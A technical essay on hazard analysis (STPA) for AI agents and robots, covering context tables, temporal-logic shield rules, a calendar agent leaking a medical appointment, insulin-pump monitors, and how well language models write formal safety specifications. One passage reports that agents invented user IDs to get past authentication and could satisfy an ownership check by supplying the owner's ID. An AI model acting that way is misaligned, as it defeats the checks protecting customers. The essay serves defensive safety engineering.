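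Nothing has failed in this scenario. The list was correct when the camera software sent it, and no requirement called for another one. A verifier that reads the same list would also approve the action, because the list omits the child. The designers could require a new list less than one second before any PLACE_ON action with a knife. They also need to decide what the planner should assume if no new list arrives, and it is safer to assume that a child is near. The robot would also need a way to see behind itself, because a new list from the same camera would still omit the child.

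**Scenario B: a blocked drawer, with no unsafe control action.** The robot puts the knife in the drawer, and the planner provides CLOSE(drawer) at the right time. A wooden spoon sticking up stops the drawer halfway. The motion controller reports "done" because the arm has finished its movement, and the robot leaves. The child can now reach the knife, which is H-1, even though every command from the planner was correct.

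A rule that checks only the planner's commands can't prevent this. The designers have to change the feedback so that the motion controller reports "done" only when a sensor shows that the drawer is shut. Leveson and Thomas call it a common flaw for a controller to assume that an earlier action succeeded, particularly when no feedback confirms it.

They also warn against writing down single causes such as "camera failure" instead of full scenarios. A list of single causes amounts to an FMEA, and analysts who write one can miss how ordinary events combine. In scenario A, the child is in danger only because of the combination of the old list, the eight-second journey and the direction of the camera.

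Finding scenarios can be quick. In one real project Thomas describes, experts on the system took less than 15 minutes to suggest why a controller might make a particular unsafe decision despite having correct information. A newer, more thorough procedure goes through the controller's responsibilities, decision procedure, beliefs, interpretation of feedback, internal state and other inputs. Thomas reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable and often reveals previously unknown flaws, but has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach.

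### Context tables

The eight statements above came from asking four questions about each action, but the analyst still has to think of the dangerous contexts. Thomas's 2013 thesis describes a more systematic method. The analyst divides the context into variables, lists every combination of their values, and judges each combination.

The analyst derives the variables from the hazards. In Thomas's example, a machine treats tumours with a proton beam, and one hazard is "the machine irradiates a prohibited area of the patient". This hazard gives two variables, the area about to receive the beam and the areas that must not receive it. The analyst then breaks the first variable down into the beam settings and the patient's position, and breaks the patient's position down into the position of the table and where the patient is on it. For the robot, H-1 refers to a knife and a child, so their positions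 are variables. H-3 adds whether an adult is waiting for the knife.

The table for PLACE_ON(knife, table) assumes that the robot is at the table with the knife in its hand:

| Row | Where is the child? | Is an adult waiting for the knife at the table? | Hazardous if the planner provides the action? | Hazardous if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near the table | no | yes, H-1 | no |
| 2 | near the table | yes | yes, H-1 | yes, H-3 |
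| 3 | elsewhere in the home | no | yes, H-1 | no |
| 4 | elsewhere in the home | yes | no | yes, H-3 |
| 5 | not in the home | no | no | no |
| 6 | not in the home | yes | no | yes, H-3 |

Thomas's tables also have columns for an action that comes too early or too late. An action that is right for its context, such as opening a train's doors during an emergency, can still be dangerous if it comes too late.

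Rows 1 and 2 give UCA-1, and row 3 gives UCA-2. DESPITE would treat row 3 as safe because its danger condition is child_near(table). But the definition of an unsafe control action includes the worst-case environment. With nobody there to pick it up, the knife could lie on the table for an hour, and in the worst case the child comes in during that time. Row 4 differs only in that an adult is waiting. Its verdict of "no" assumes the adult will pick up the knife straight away, and the analyst should write that assumption down.

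In row 2, both choices are hazardous. The designers could rank injury above delay, so that the robot keeps the knife and tells the adult why. Adding an action for handing over the knife handle-first might be better, but the analysts would then have to find its unsafe control actions too.

Conflicts like this can reveal problems in real designs. Thomas analysed a valve in a nuclear power plant that isolates a steam generator if one of its tubes or pipes breaks. Closing the valve contains the leak but also removes one way of cooling the reactor. The table had 16 rows, covering every combination of four yes-or-no variables: whether a tube had ruptured, whether the water pipe was leaking, whether the steam pipe was leaking, and whether the backup systems could provide enough cooling. In seven rows, something had broken and backup cooling was inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open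 were both hazardous.

After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas found that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven cases. The existing controllers didn't take backup cooling into account and could close the valve after any rupture. Thomas suggested leaving it open in one of the seven cases and closing it in the other six, but asked for experts to review this suggestion. An analyst who lists only the dangerous cases that come to mind could easily miss such a conflict, because it appears only when someone judges both acting and not acting in the same context.

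A context table also provides a simple test of a specification. Thomas points out that a controller can avoid a hazardous context only if its process model includes the variables that define it. Likewise, a verifier whose only variable for the child is child_near(table) can't distinguish row 3 from row 5. But each new variable multiplies the number of rows, which becomes a serious problem for an agent with many tools and changing surroundings.

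### Letting an algorithm judge the rows

Thomas's method can generate the rows automatically, but engineers still decide which are hazardous. *FSTPA-I*, by Asare, Lach and Stankovic, describes a formal procedure that also determines which are hazardous. The engineer supplies the state variables and their possible values, specifies whether each action takes effect immediately or takes time, and lists the states and timings that are impossible or hazardous.

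The procedure uses this to build a graph of the system's expected safe behaviour, then changes the graph for one action at a time. "Omission" means the action never takes effect. "Commission" means it can occur in every safe state where it is possible. Asare and colleagues derive four more conditions from these two: the action starts too early, starts too late, stops too early or stops too late. If the changed graph contains a state or timing on the engineer's list of hazards, the procedure marks the action as hazardous under that condition.

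Their simplest example is a high-energy power source behind a door. The door can be open or closed and the power on or off, which gives four states. The power should be off whenever the door is open, but a computer needs a moment to detect that the door has opened. The specification therefore allows "door open, power on" for a short time, t_safe. The procedure applies omission to the power-off command by considering what happens if the command is never sent. The power can then stay on beyond t_safe while the door is open, so the omission is hazardous.

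Asare and colleagues also compared the procedure with a manual STPA analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft that astronauts capture with a robotic arm. Both analyses found the same five hazards, but the procedure identified more ways for them to occur. In one, the spacecraft does not carry out an emergency separation command even though the ground station has enabled it. In the manual analysis, the engineers had also linked one cause to the wrong hazard because they had changed the context without saying so. The procedure's designers chose this single example and had not yet built a software tool. The comparison suggests that formal definitions help more with consistency than with discovering new kinds of hazard.

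The procedure still needs human judgment because it can detect only the hazards that the engineer has listed. If the engineer listed "knife on the table, child near the table" but not "knife on the table, child elsewhere, no adult at the table", the procedure would classify row 3 as safe. Asare and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the safety constraints is still largely manual.

### Where human judgment enters

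The boundary determines which solutions the analysts consider. If they include only the robot, they will look for changes to the robot. If they also include the drawer, they may notice that it needs a childproof latch, which would protect the child even when the robot makes a mistake.

The choice of losses affects every later step. In an analysis of automatic train doors, Thomas considers a train stopped at a platform, with no emergency and nobody caught in the doorway. Keeping the doors closed here is not hazardous, because the losses cover only injuries and people trapped in an emergency. Thomas notes that the verdict would change if inconvenience to passengers were a loss. Likewise, the two losses for the robot don't include privacy, so nothing in the analysis would stop it from sending video of the child to a stranger. Leveson and Thomas suggest a partial check. If analysts notice an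 important unsafe action they can't link to any hazard, the list of hazards is probably incomplete.

Nobody has a procedure that is certain to find every variable. Thomas says the method relies on the user to identify the relevant ones. CAPSafe is a good starting point for analysts of household robots, though its list of hazards and causes is incomplete. In it, Farag and colleagues link each cause of a hazard to a robot action and to the object properties that determine whether the action is dangerous. They chose the hazards and causes from earlier research, brainstorming and suggestions from a language model.

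The verdict on a row can also be a matter of opinion. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors could let passengers fall out, but keeping them closed could trap people with the fire. Thomas marks opening them as hazardous and proposes changes outside the door controller, namely letting passengers escape into the next carriage and making the train brake. Thomas also advises analysts to record the reasons for every verdict, including those for rows they consider safe. The robot's designers might mark a high shelf as a safe place for knives because the child can't reach it, and anyone reviewing the table a year later will need to know that reason.

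## Turning unsafe actions into rules a machine can check

A verifier can't apply the sentence "the planner puts the knife on the table when a child is near" until somebody writes it as a formula over variables the verifier can read. Designers create a hazard-derived specification by translating unsafe control actions into rules in this way. The logical form of each rule follows almost mechanically from the type of unsafe action, but choosing the variables and making sure their values are true takes more judgment.

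### One pattern for each type

Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, derives formal rules from the parts of each unsafe control action. For an action a and a context C, the type determines the rule:

- If providing a in C is hazardous, the rule is G(C → ¬a), or "never a while C".
- If withholding a in C is hazardous, the rule is G(C → F≤t a), or "whenever C holds, do a within t seconds". The analyst has to choose t.

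Errors of order and duration also become temporal rules. The table translates six of the household robot's unsafe control actions. An action name, such as place_on, is true at the moment the planner gives that command, and "ready" means the robot is at the drawer holding the knife.

| Unsafe control action | Formula | Can a shield enforce it by blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1, provided | G(child_near → ¬place_on) | yes |
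| UCA-8, not provided | G(adult_waiting ∧ holding_knife ∧ ¬child_near → F≤10 (place_on ∨ child_near)) | no |
| UCA-4, too early | G(open ∧ other_knives_inside ∧ child_near → ready) | yes |
| UCA-5, too late | G(place_in ∧ child_near → F≤2 close) | no |
| UCA-6, stopped too soon | G(stop_closing ∧ knife_inside ∧ child_home → drawer_shut) | yes, if stopping takes a command |
| UCA-7, applied too long | G(moving ∧ holding_knife ∧ child_in_path → X ¬moving) | no |

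Blocking works where the planner can break the rule only by giving a command, but the planner breaks the rules for UCA-5 and UCA-8 by doing nothing. A shield could refuse every command except "close" until the drawer is shut. That would stop the robot from leaving, but an idle robot would still leave the knife within reach. To enforce the rule, the shield must be able to close the drawer itself. It must also check in advance whether the robot can meet the deadline. If a full drawer takes three seconds to close, the robot can't meet the two-second deadline once the knife is inside, so the shield has to refuse "place in" while the child is near.

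UCA-7 raises a different problem, because a single MOVE_TO command may last eight seconds. A shield that checks commands only when the planner issues them cannot act if a child steps into the robot's path during the motion. The shield has to monitor continuously and be able to stop the arm.

Rules of this kind need exceptions. In the formula for UCA-8, the last term cancels the duty to put the knife down if a child arrives. Without that term, if a child ran up after five seconds and stayed, the robot would be both required to put the knife down and forbidden to do so. The formula for UCA-6 still has a similar flaw, since it forbids the robot to stop closing the drawer even when a child's fingers are in the gap. The designers could add "or a hand is in the gap", but they would then need a sensor that detects hands.

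A program can search for such conflicts. If H₁ describes the contexts in which providing an action is hazardous and H₂ those in which withholding it is, the rules conflict whenever some state satisfies H₁ ∧ H₂. Thomas proposes running this check on the context tables, and also generates the controller's behaviour from them. For the train doors, the result is:

open = (aligned ∧ stopped) ∨ (emergency ∧ stopped) ∨ (closing_on_person ∧ stopped).

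The doors open at a platform because passengers need to get on and off, and the other two conditions are for safety. Suppose the train has stopped between stations, there is no emergency, and the doors are closing on somebody. The tables mark both opening the doors and not opening them as hazardous in this context. Under the formula, the doors open. That may well be the better choice, but the engineers should make it knowingly.

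### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply hazard analysis to a software agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent has tools to list events, update an event and send an email. In their example, a user enters an appointment for noon the next day, with a title that names treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment overlaps with a work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., the user agrees, and the agent's notification email discloses the appointment to colleagues. There is no attacker, and every tool works as designed.

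Doshi and colleagues adapt the steps of STPA to find such hazards in advance. They list the people the agent affects, ask what each of them values, and define the violation of each value as a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. Finally, they turn each requirement into a specification that software can enforce.

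| | Privacy | Timely communication |
|---|---|---|
| Who values it | the user | the other attendees |
| Loss | private information leaks | news of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it. | REQ2: After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees. |
| Specification | SPEC1: Event details are private to non-attendees, and information derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data private to its recipient. | SPEC2: One email to every attendee directly follows each update. |

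SPEC1 is an information-flow rule, which limits where data may go, and SPEC2 is an ordering rule. SPEC1 would have protected the user even if no one had recognised that the appointment was sensitive, because Bob is not on the attendee list recorded in the calendar.

The two specifications then feed four tiers of enforcement:

- A blocklist contains flows that the system always refuses, such as private data going into an email.
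- A mustlist contains flows that have to happen, such as the emails after an update.
- An allowlist contains flows that need no confirmation, such as the first email to each attendee after an update.
- The confirmation tier contains flows that the user must approve, such as including private information in an email.

Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid any email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. Others, they suggest, might hide unrelated events from the model before it writes, or ask for confirmation only when an email goes outside the company. The cautious option is incompatible with SPEC2, because an agent that has to read the calendar to find a conflict could never send the emails that the mustlist requires.

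### Labels on tools and data

To enforce SPEC1, the system has to know who may read each piece of data. One way to record this is to attach a set of permitted readers. Data derived from two sources may go only to people who may read both:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), and send_email(p, z) is allowed only if p ∈ readers(z).

The permitted readers are {user} for the medical appointment and {user, Bob} for the meeting. An email that draws on both can be read only by the user, so the system refuses to send it to Bob. It also blocks the harmless message "our meeting is now at 3 p.m.", because the agent chose the new time by looking at the appointment. Read strictly, SPEC1 forbids the notification that SPEC2 requires. The designers need a step that releases one particular fact, such as the new time, after the user has confirmed it or through a fixed template.

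A language model makes the tracking harder. The agent's software usually adds each tool's output to the text the model reads, so any output may influence everything the model writes later. If every output is treated as an influence, one private event causes every later email to be labeled private. Estimating which outputs mattered would avoid this, but the labels would then be guesses.

Something also has to supply the labels, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has only a few optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory, with at least three kinds: what a tool can do (read, write, execute), whether data is confidential, and whether an output is verified. A rule could then stop all data labeled "private" from reaching any tool labeled "external write". A label could also be "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user.

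They expect that a company can trust the labels on its own tools, but think an open market would need certification or trusted vendors. This caution seems justified, since Shi and colleagues found that roughly a tenth of tool descriptions don't match the code.

### The check in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model rather than a working agent. They described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a logical modelling language whose analyser tries every possible execution up to a chosen size. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that is not allowed to receive it. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules and none once the rules were added. It still found useful runs in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants. Searching for useful runs is worth copying because it reveals rules that forbid too much.

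The result holds only for the tools in the model and for executions within the size limit. If the agent later gets a tool that shares the whole calendar, the check has to be run again. The analyser also doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If the calendar software mislabels the appointment's title as "public", the formula for a leak stays false even when the email discloses the title.

This is a five-page vision paper, and its authors had not yet built the policy engine that would intercept real tool calls. A few months later, three of them co-wrote a follow-up, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which tests rules on running agents. The researchers wrapped MCP tools in checks instead of using a label-based engine. They took the rules for an airline agent and an in-car assistant from existing benchmarks. For an agent that handles medical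 records, they had a language model write some rules and derived others with an automated STPA tool. That tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and the researchers used a small random sample of them.

Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements across the three agents. Most of these needed only a simple check on a tool call, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer. Only five needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking. The calendar agent, which needs both, is unusual by this count. But the count may not apply to agents that combine private data from many sources, since an airline's booking agent has much less opportunity to include one person's private information in an email to another.

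The 33 requirements that code could not enforce fall into four groups: the agent's tone, the ban on made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and rules that call for common sense. All four depend largely on what the agent writes or on how it understands the user.

### Words that need thresholds and records

Each step of the translation replaces a word with something narrower. In SPEC2, "promptly notify" from REQ2 becomes one email per attendee directly after the update, so a blank email satisfies the rule. REQ1 protects the user's personal reasons for a change, but SPEC1 protects event details, so it may not cover a reason that the user typed into the chat and never put in the calendar.

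"Near" needs a distance, and the right distance depends on timing. Suppose an adult is waiting at the table and the robot is about to put the knife down. A child can reach 0.5 metres and walks at 1 metre per second. The robot's list of people may be one second old, putting the knife down takes a second, and the adult needs another second to pick it up. For the adult to get there first, the child must be farther away than

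d = 0.5 + 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3.5 metres.

That distance spans most of a kitchen. A designer who finds it too cautious can speed up the camera or have the robot hand over the knife directly, but can't safely shorten the distance just to make the robot more useful.

Even when a rule has a threshold, the verifier may lack the data to check it. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing household robots, gives two rules for an oven. A verifier can check "If the oven is on, it must eventually be off" from the list of planned actions alone. "While the oven is on, no kitchen paper is near it" depends on the positions of objects, which a high-level plan doesn't contain, so a verifier can check it only in a detailed simulation or at run time.

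"Private" is harder to turn into a rule because no instrument measures it. Hong and colleagues tried to recover a privacy rule from the test data of CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for sales agents. In one task, the agent should refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a potential customer is qualified. In another, it should answer nearly the same question, so no single rule fits both. In a calendar, a rule can use the attendee list as a substitute because somebody already maintains that list for another purpose.

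Designers can sometimes make a vague rule checkable by changing what it covers. The airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a weaker but precise version that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Under this rule, a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation, and the agent could still promise compensation in words.

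The variables also need to come from a source the agent can't influence. To check who owns a ticket, Hong and colleagues added a user ID to the arguments of the cancellation tool, but the agent supplies that ID, so it can pass the check by filling in the owner's ID without having verified the customer. This is a realistic worry because Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which agents invented user IDs to get past authentication. A safer design reads the ID from the login session. Likewise, the robot's verifier should take the child's position from the camera software, not from the planner's description of the kitchen.

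Other rules need knowledge that the programmers don't have. Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable rules for the medical agent because an expert would have had to list, for example, the right dosage units for each drug.

### How accurately language models translate rules

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so many designers let a language model draft them. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck, partly because only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were correct on the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower figure is for GPT-4o without special training, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that Zuo and colleagues trained on the task.

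Zuo and colleagues gave the models descriptions of planning problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. They compared each output with a correct version, using an algorithm that recognises equivalent problems even when the code differs. They needed this comparison because 94.4% of GPT-4o's outputs were solvable, so a planner would have accepted nearly all of them, including the many that described the wrong problem.

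The figures have two weaknesses for someone building a verifier. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that two of the three domains don't use, which is more a mistake of convention than of understanding. More importantly, the researchers supplied the actions with their preconditions and effects, so the models wrote only the objects, the initial state and the goal. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a model writes safety rules. *PDDLCoder* describes a newer test that withholds the preconditions and effects and runs the resulting plans in a simulated environment, which is closer to what a builder needs.

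The figures are also out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium tasks with the same equivalence check. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 got 93% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 97%. The older GPT-4.1-mini got only 18%, so the tasks were not unusually easy.

Problems with time and numbers were much harder to match. After up to two rounds of repair, GPT-5.5's outputs were structurally identical to the reference in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7's in 25%, although more than 90% passed every automatic check. A different encoding can still be correct, so these figures understate accuracy. But deadlines such as the robot's two seconds are among these harder problems, and passing the automatic checks is weak evidence that a model got them right. In one of those checks, a language model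 compared the code with the description. When Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13.

A model may also write a formula for something the vocabulary can't express. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 informal goals from employees of their company, half of which had no correct translation in the given domain. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 untranslatable goals, even though the prompt explained how to decline. In a safety specification, this error would hide a missing context variable. For example, if a designer asks for a rule about children and the vocabulary has no term for children, the model might write a formula about people instead.

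SENTINEL comes closest to the task of writing safety rules. Zhan and colleagues had models translate English rules for household robots into temporal logic and tested whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference formula.

| Model | All rules | Rules about forbidden states | Rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 50.2% | 95.9% |
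| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 78.9% | 94.9% |

Rules about forbidden states have the simplest logical form, yet the models got them wrong far more often. They are also the easiest rules for a shield to enforce by blocking. These models date from 2025, and given the progress on Planetarium's tasks, current ones would probably do better. But even if a model has a 97% chance of translating each rule correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 rules of a specification right is only 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%.

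A designer has no reference formula to compare with, but does have the context tables from the hazard analysis, and can evaluate the formulas on every row. In the table for putting the knife on the table, the rule for UCA-1 permits the action when the child is elsewhere in the home and no adult is waiting. The analysts had marked that row as hazardous, so the specification lacks the rule for UCA-2. With both rules in place, the robot may put the knife down only if

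¬child_home ∨ (adult_waiting ∧ ¬child_near),

which forbids the action in every row where the analysts marked providing it as hazardous and permits it in the other three.

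## Testing whether hazard-derived rules close the gap

Passing every row of the context table is a limited test, because the same analysts chose its columns. A harder test is whether a hazard-derived specification stops the six kinds of harmful plan that the verifier previously approved.

| How the harmful plan passes | Effect of a hazard-derived specification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | Narrows the gap | Analysts derive variables from hazards instead of from the task, so the child's position gets in. A variable tied to no listed hazard stays out. |
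| Unused variable | Closes it for the listed hazards | Analysts judge each action against every combination of the variables in its context table. |
| Permitted steps that combine into harm | Narrows it | A rule against a hazardous state covers every sequence that leads there, if the model predicts that state. |
| Action too late or missing | Narrows it | Analysts ask about omission and delay for each action, which yields duties as well as prohibitions. The shield still needs a way to carry out the duties. |
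| Free text | Leaves it open | Analysts can list a false reassurance as a hazard, but a formula can't recognise one. Fixed templates help with some messages. |
| False reading | Narrows it | Loss scenarios lead designers to fresher data and better sensors. The rule still accepts whatever value it receives. |

The braking accident at Warsaw shows why hazard-derived rules often narrow the gap without closing it. An analyst who asks what happens if the thrust reversers don't deploy soon enough will find the missing requirement. But the analyst must still think of a landing in which one wheel makes firm contact nine seconds after the other, and none of the four questions leads to that case.

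### Completeness relative to a list

Suppose the analysts have listed the control actions A, the context variables V and the hazards H. Their analysis is complete relative to these lists if they have judged every action in A, for each of the four types, in every combination of values of V, and the specification has a rule for each case that leads to a hazard in H. A program can check this completeness, but it can't check whether A, V and H are the right lists.

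Asare and colleagues describe a cargo spacecraft using six variables with two values each and one with three, which gives 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible states. Each state has 14 possible transitions. A program could go through all of them, but none of the 192 states represents an astronaut working outside the station near the robotic arm.

An analyst who misjudges one row loses one rule, but an analyst who misses a loss or overlooks a group of people can lose many. For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues considered the user and the other attendees. If another team had already planned to use the meeting room at 3 p.m., the agent could displace them without breaking either specification, because nobody had asked what that team values.

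Relative completeness is still useful because it gives reviewers a short list to check. A nurse or a parent can read seven variables and notice that one is missing, but would learn little from reading 192 states.

### Monitors for an artificial pancreas

The closest direct experiments come from medicine. An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes by measuring blood glucose and adjusting an insulin pump, typically every five minutes. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) built a monitor that checks the controller's commands before they reach the pump. They based its rules on the accident model behind STPA and listed two hazards: too much insulin, which can push glucose low enough to cause seizures or death, and too little, which lets glucose rise and damage tissue.

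From these hazards they chose four variables: the glucose level BG, its rate of change BG′, the insulin still active in the body (IOB, for "insulin on board"), and its rate of change IOB′. The controller can decrease, increase, stop or keep the insulin. The first of their twelve rules is

G(BG > target ∧ BG′ > 0 ∧ IOB′ < 0 ∧ IOB < β₁ → ¬decrease).

Under one rule, the controller must not reduce insulin while glucose is above target and rising, if active insulin is falling and below β₁. The hazard analysis gives the form of this rule but not the value of β₁. To find it, Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the controller's software and recorded the simulated runs that became hazardous. An optimiser then set each threshold so that the rule covered the hazardous data as tightly as possible.

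Even this small rule set omits a case. None of the published rules against decreasing insulin applies when glucose is above target and exactly steady, because each requires glucose to be rising or falling. Glucose rarely stays exactly steady for long, so the omission may be harmless, but a program that enumerates the combinations would have found it.

The tests used 20 simulated patients in two simulators, with 882 injected faults per patient. The researchers labelled hazards using an established glucose risk index, so the labels didn't come from the rules. The table gives error rates over individual readings, with allowance for alarms that come some time before the hazard.

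| Monitor | Glucosym: missed | Glucosym: false alarms | UVA-Padova: missed | UVA-Padova: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 32% | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Prediction from a patient model | 33% | 2% | under 1% | 1% |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 1% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Hazard-derived rules, thresholds not learned | 21% | 1% | under 1% | 5% |
| Hazard-derived rules, learned thresholds | under 1% | 1% or less | 2% | under 1% |

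The guideline monitor is the closest equivalent to policy-derived rules. It requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, change slowly, and return from extreme values within a set time. The fairest comparison is with the fourth row, which shows the hazard-derived rules without learned thresholds, because the monitor in the last row had also learned from each patient's data. The rules in the fourth row missed fewer hazards than the guideline monitor in one simulator and raised far fewer false alarms in the other. In the second simulator, however, the patient model missed about as few hazards as these rules and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison with the guideline monitor also doesn't isolate the effect of where the rules came from, because that monitor uses only glucose, while the hazard-derived rules also use active insulin and the controller's command.

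Learned thresholds made a large difference in the first simulator, but they transferred poorly to new patients. Zhou and colleagues set thresholds using 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. For the three patients they report, these thresholds missed 21% to 28% of hazards, compared with at most 2% for thresholds learned from each patient's own data. Someone who tunes the household robot's safe distance in one kitchen should expect a similar problem in the next.

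The low false-alarm rates are also less impressive when measured over a whole night. Each simulation covered about 12 hours, and the best monitor's false-alarm rate over an entire run was 12% in one simulator and 10% in the other.

### From detection to prevention

When the hazard-derived monitor with learned thresholds could also correct the controller's commands, it prevented 54% of the hazards. With the same corrective actions, a decision tree prevented 40.3% and the patient model 4.3%. The hazard-derived monitor's unnecessary corrections caused eight new hazards, compared with 227 for the decision tree. The researchers note that having only an insulin pump limited the result, because a pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered.

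In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) reran 6,545 hazardous simulations to study prevention more closely. Rules alone prevented 50.9% of the hazards, and a learned model alone prevented 52.7%. The rules identified the right kind of correction but not the dose, while the learned model gave a dose that could be wrong for the context. A system that combined them prevented 92.8%. In 11,095 harmless simulations, it intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% and caused no new hazards. Another learned controller prevented 85.4% of the hazards, but it intervened in 96.9% of the harmless simulations and created hazards in 21.3%.

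This matters for rules that require an action. A formula can require the robot to move a knife out of a child's reach within ten seconds, but something else has to work out how to do it.

Both studies tested only the two hazards for which the researchers had written rules. The simulated patients didn't eat or exercise during a run, and the main experiments assumed that the sensor data was correct. When the later study tampered with the sensors, prevention fell from 92.8% to 88.7%, even with a detector for such attacks. The results are therefore good evidence that hazard-derived rules can catch listed hazards, but they provide almost no evidence about unlisted ones. Zhou and colleagues also limit their method to systems whose unsafe states a designer can define formally using state variables, a description that fits an insulin pump much better than an email assistant.

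No published experiment appears to compare hazard-derived rules with policy-derived rules on a language-model agent. Doshi and colleagues tested their hazard-derived rules only on a logical model, and their follow-up didn't measure which rules prevented more harm.

### STPA compared with other methods

There is more evidence on the earlier step of finding the hazards, but it is mixed. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, sponsored a comparison of six approaches to finding hazards in digital controls at nuclear plants. Engineers first presented it in September 2013. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record of a later presentation lists four primary approaches: event trees, STPA, function-level FMEA and component-level FMEA. The comparison found that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. For the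 household robot, this would mean adding a component-level FMEA of the gripper and cameras once the designers know which parts they will use.

Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and got results similar to those of an STPA analysis of the same system. In the earlier STPA study, they had found 14 inadequate control commands or events in the first step and judged the effort moderate. Since the same lead author worked on both analyses, knowledge from the first may have carried over into the second and made the results more alike. Even so, the comparison is evidence against any claim that failure-based methods generally miss what STPA finds.

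A third study, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider how each function of a system could fail. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive parts. Leveson designed STPA for such systems.

Interpreting any of these comparisons requires knowing how much two teams' results differ when both use STPA on the same system. If their lists would overlap by only half, an apparent difference between methods could easily be due to the teams instead. The manual spacecraft analysis gives some reason for concern, because it included an unrecorded change of context that a second team might well not have made.

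### Hazard analysis by language models

Several groups have tried using a language model as an analyst because it can repeat an analysis many times. The early results were poor. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had two people experienced in STPA grade a model's analysis of a simple water heater. According to a summary of that period's findings by Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, less than half of the outputs for the water heater were correct, and another group found about half correct. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT in a case study and found the results unreliable without human intervention.

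Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) were more positive in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They found models effective at going through the checklist of ways a control action can be unsafe, which is the most mechanical part of the method and one where a tired person is likely to skip something.

The graders check the hazards a model lists, so they estimate precision, the fraction of listed hazards that are real. A safety specification depends more on recall, the fraction of real hazards that the model lists. Measuring recall requires some independent knowledge of the real hazards, because grading the list doesn't reveal what it omits. A model that lists ten hazards, all real, in a system with fifty has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

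*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate recent attempt. Its tool gives the model a "constitution" of 29 written principles, and the model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary code then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip a type. But the analysis is again complete only relative to a list, and here the model writes most of that list.

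The models varied widely in how many unsafe control actions they identified. Across an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Either the short lists omit a lot or the long ones contain a lot of padding. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineers scored the analyses, so it is unknown which is true or how many hazards the models missed or invented.

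Some evidence suggests that stronger models can find hazards missing from a system's description, which is what a designer would want for the missing-variable route. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse itself, then checked the results for eight safeguards, such as logging every model call and treating outside text as untrusted. An analysis by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 contained all eight, while one by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini contained three. The stronger pair also identified all eight for an unrelated code-review assistant whose description never mentioned logging, version control of the model or malicious instructions.

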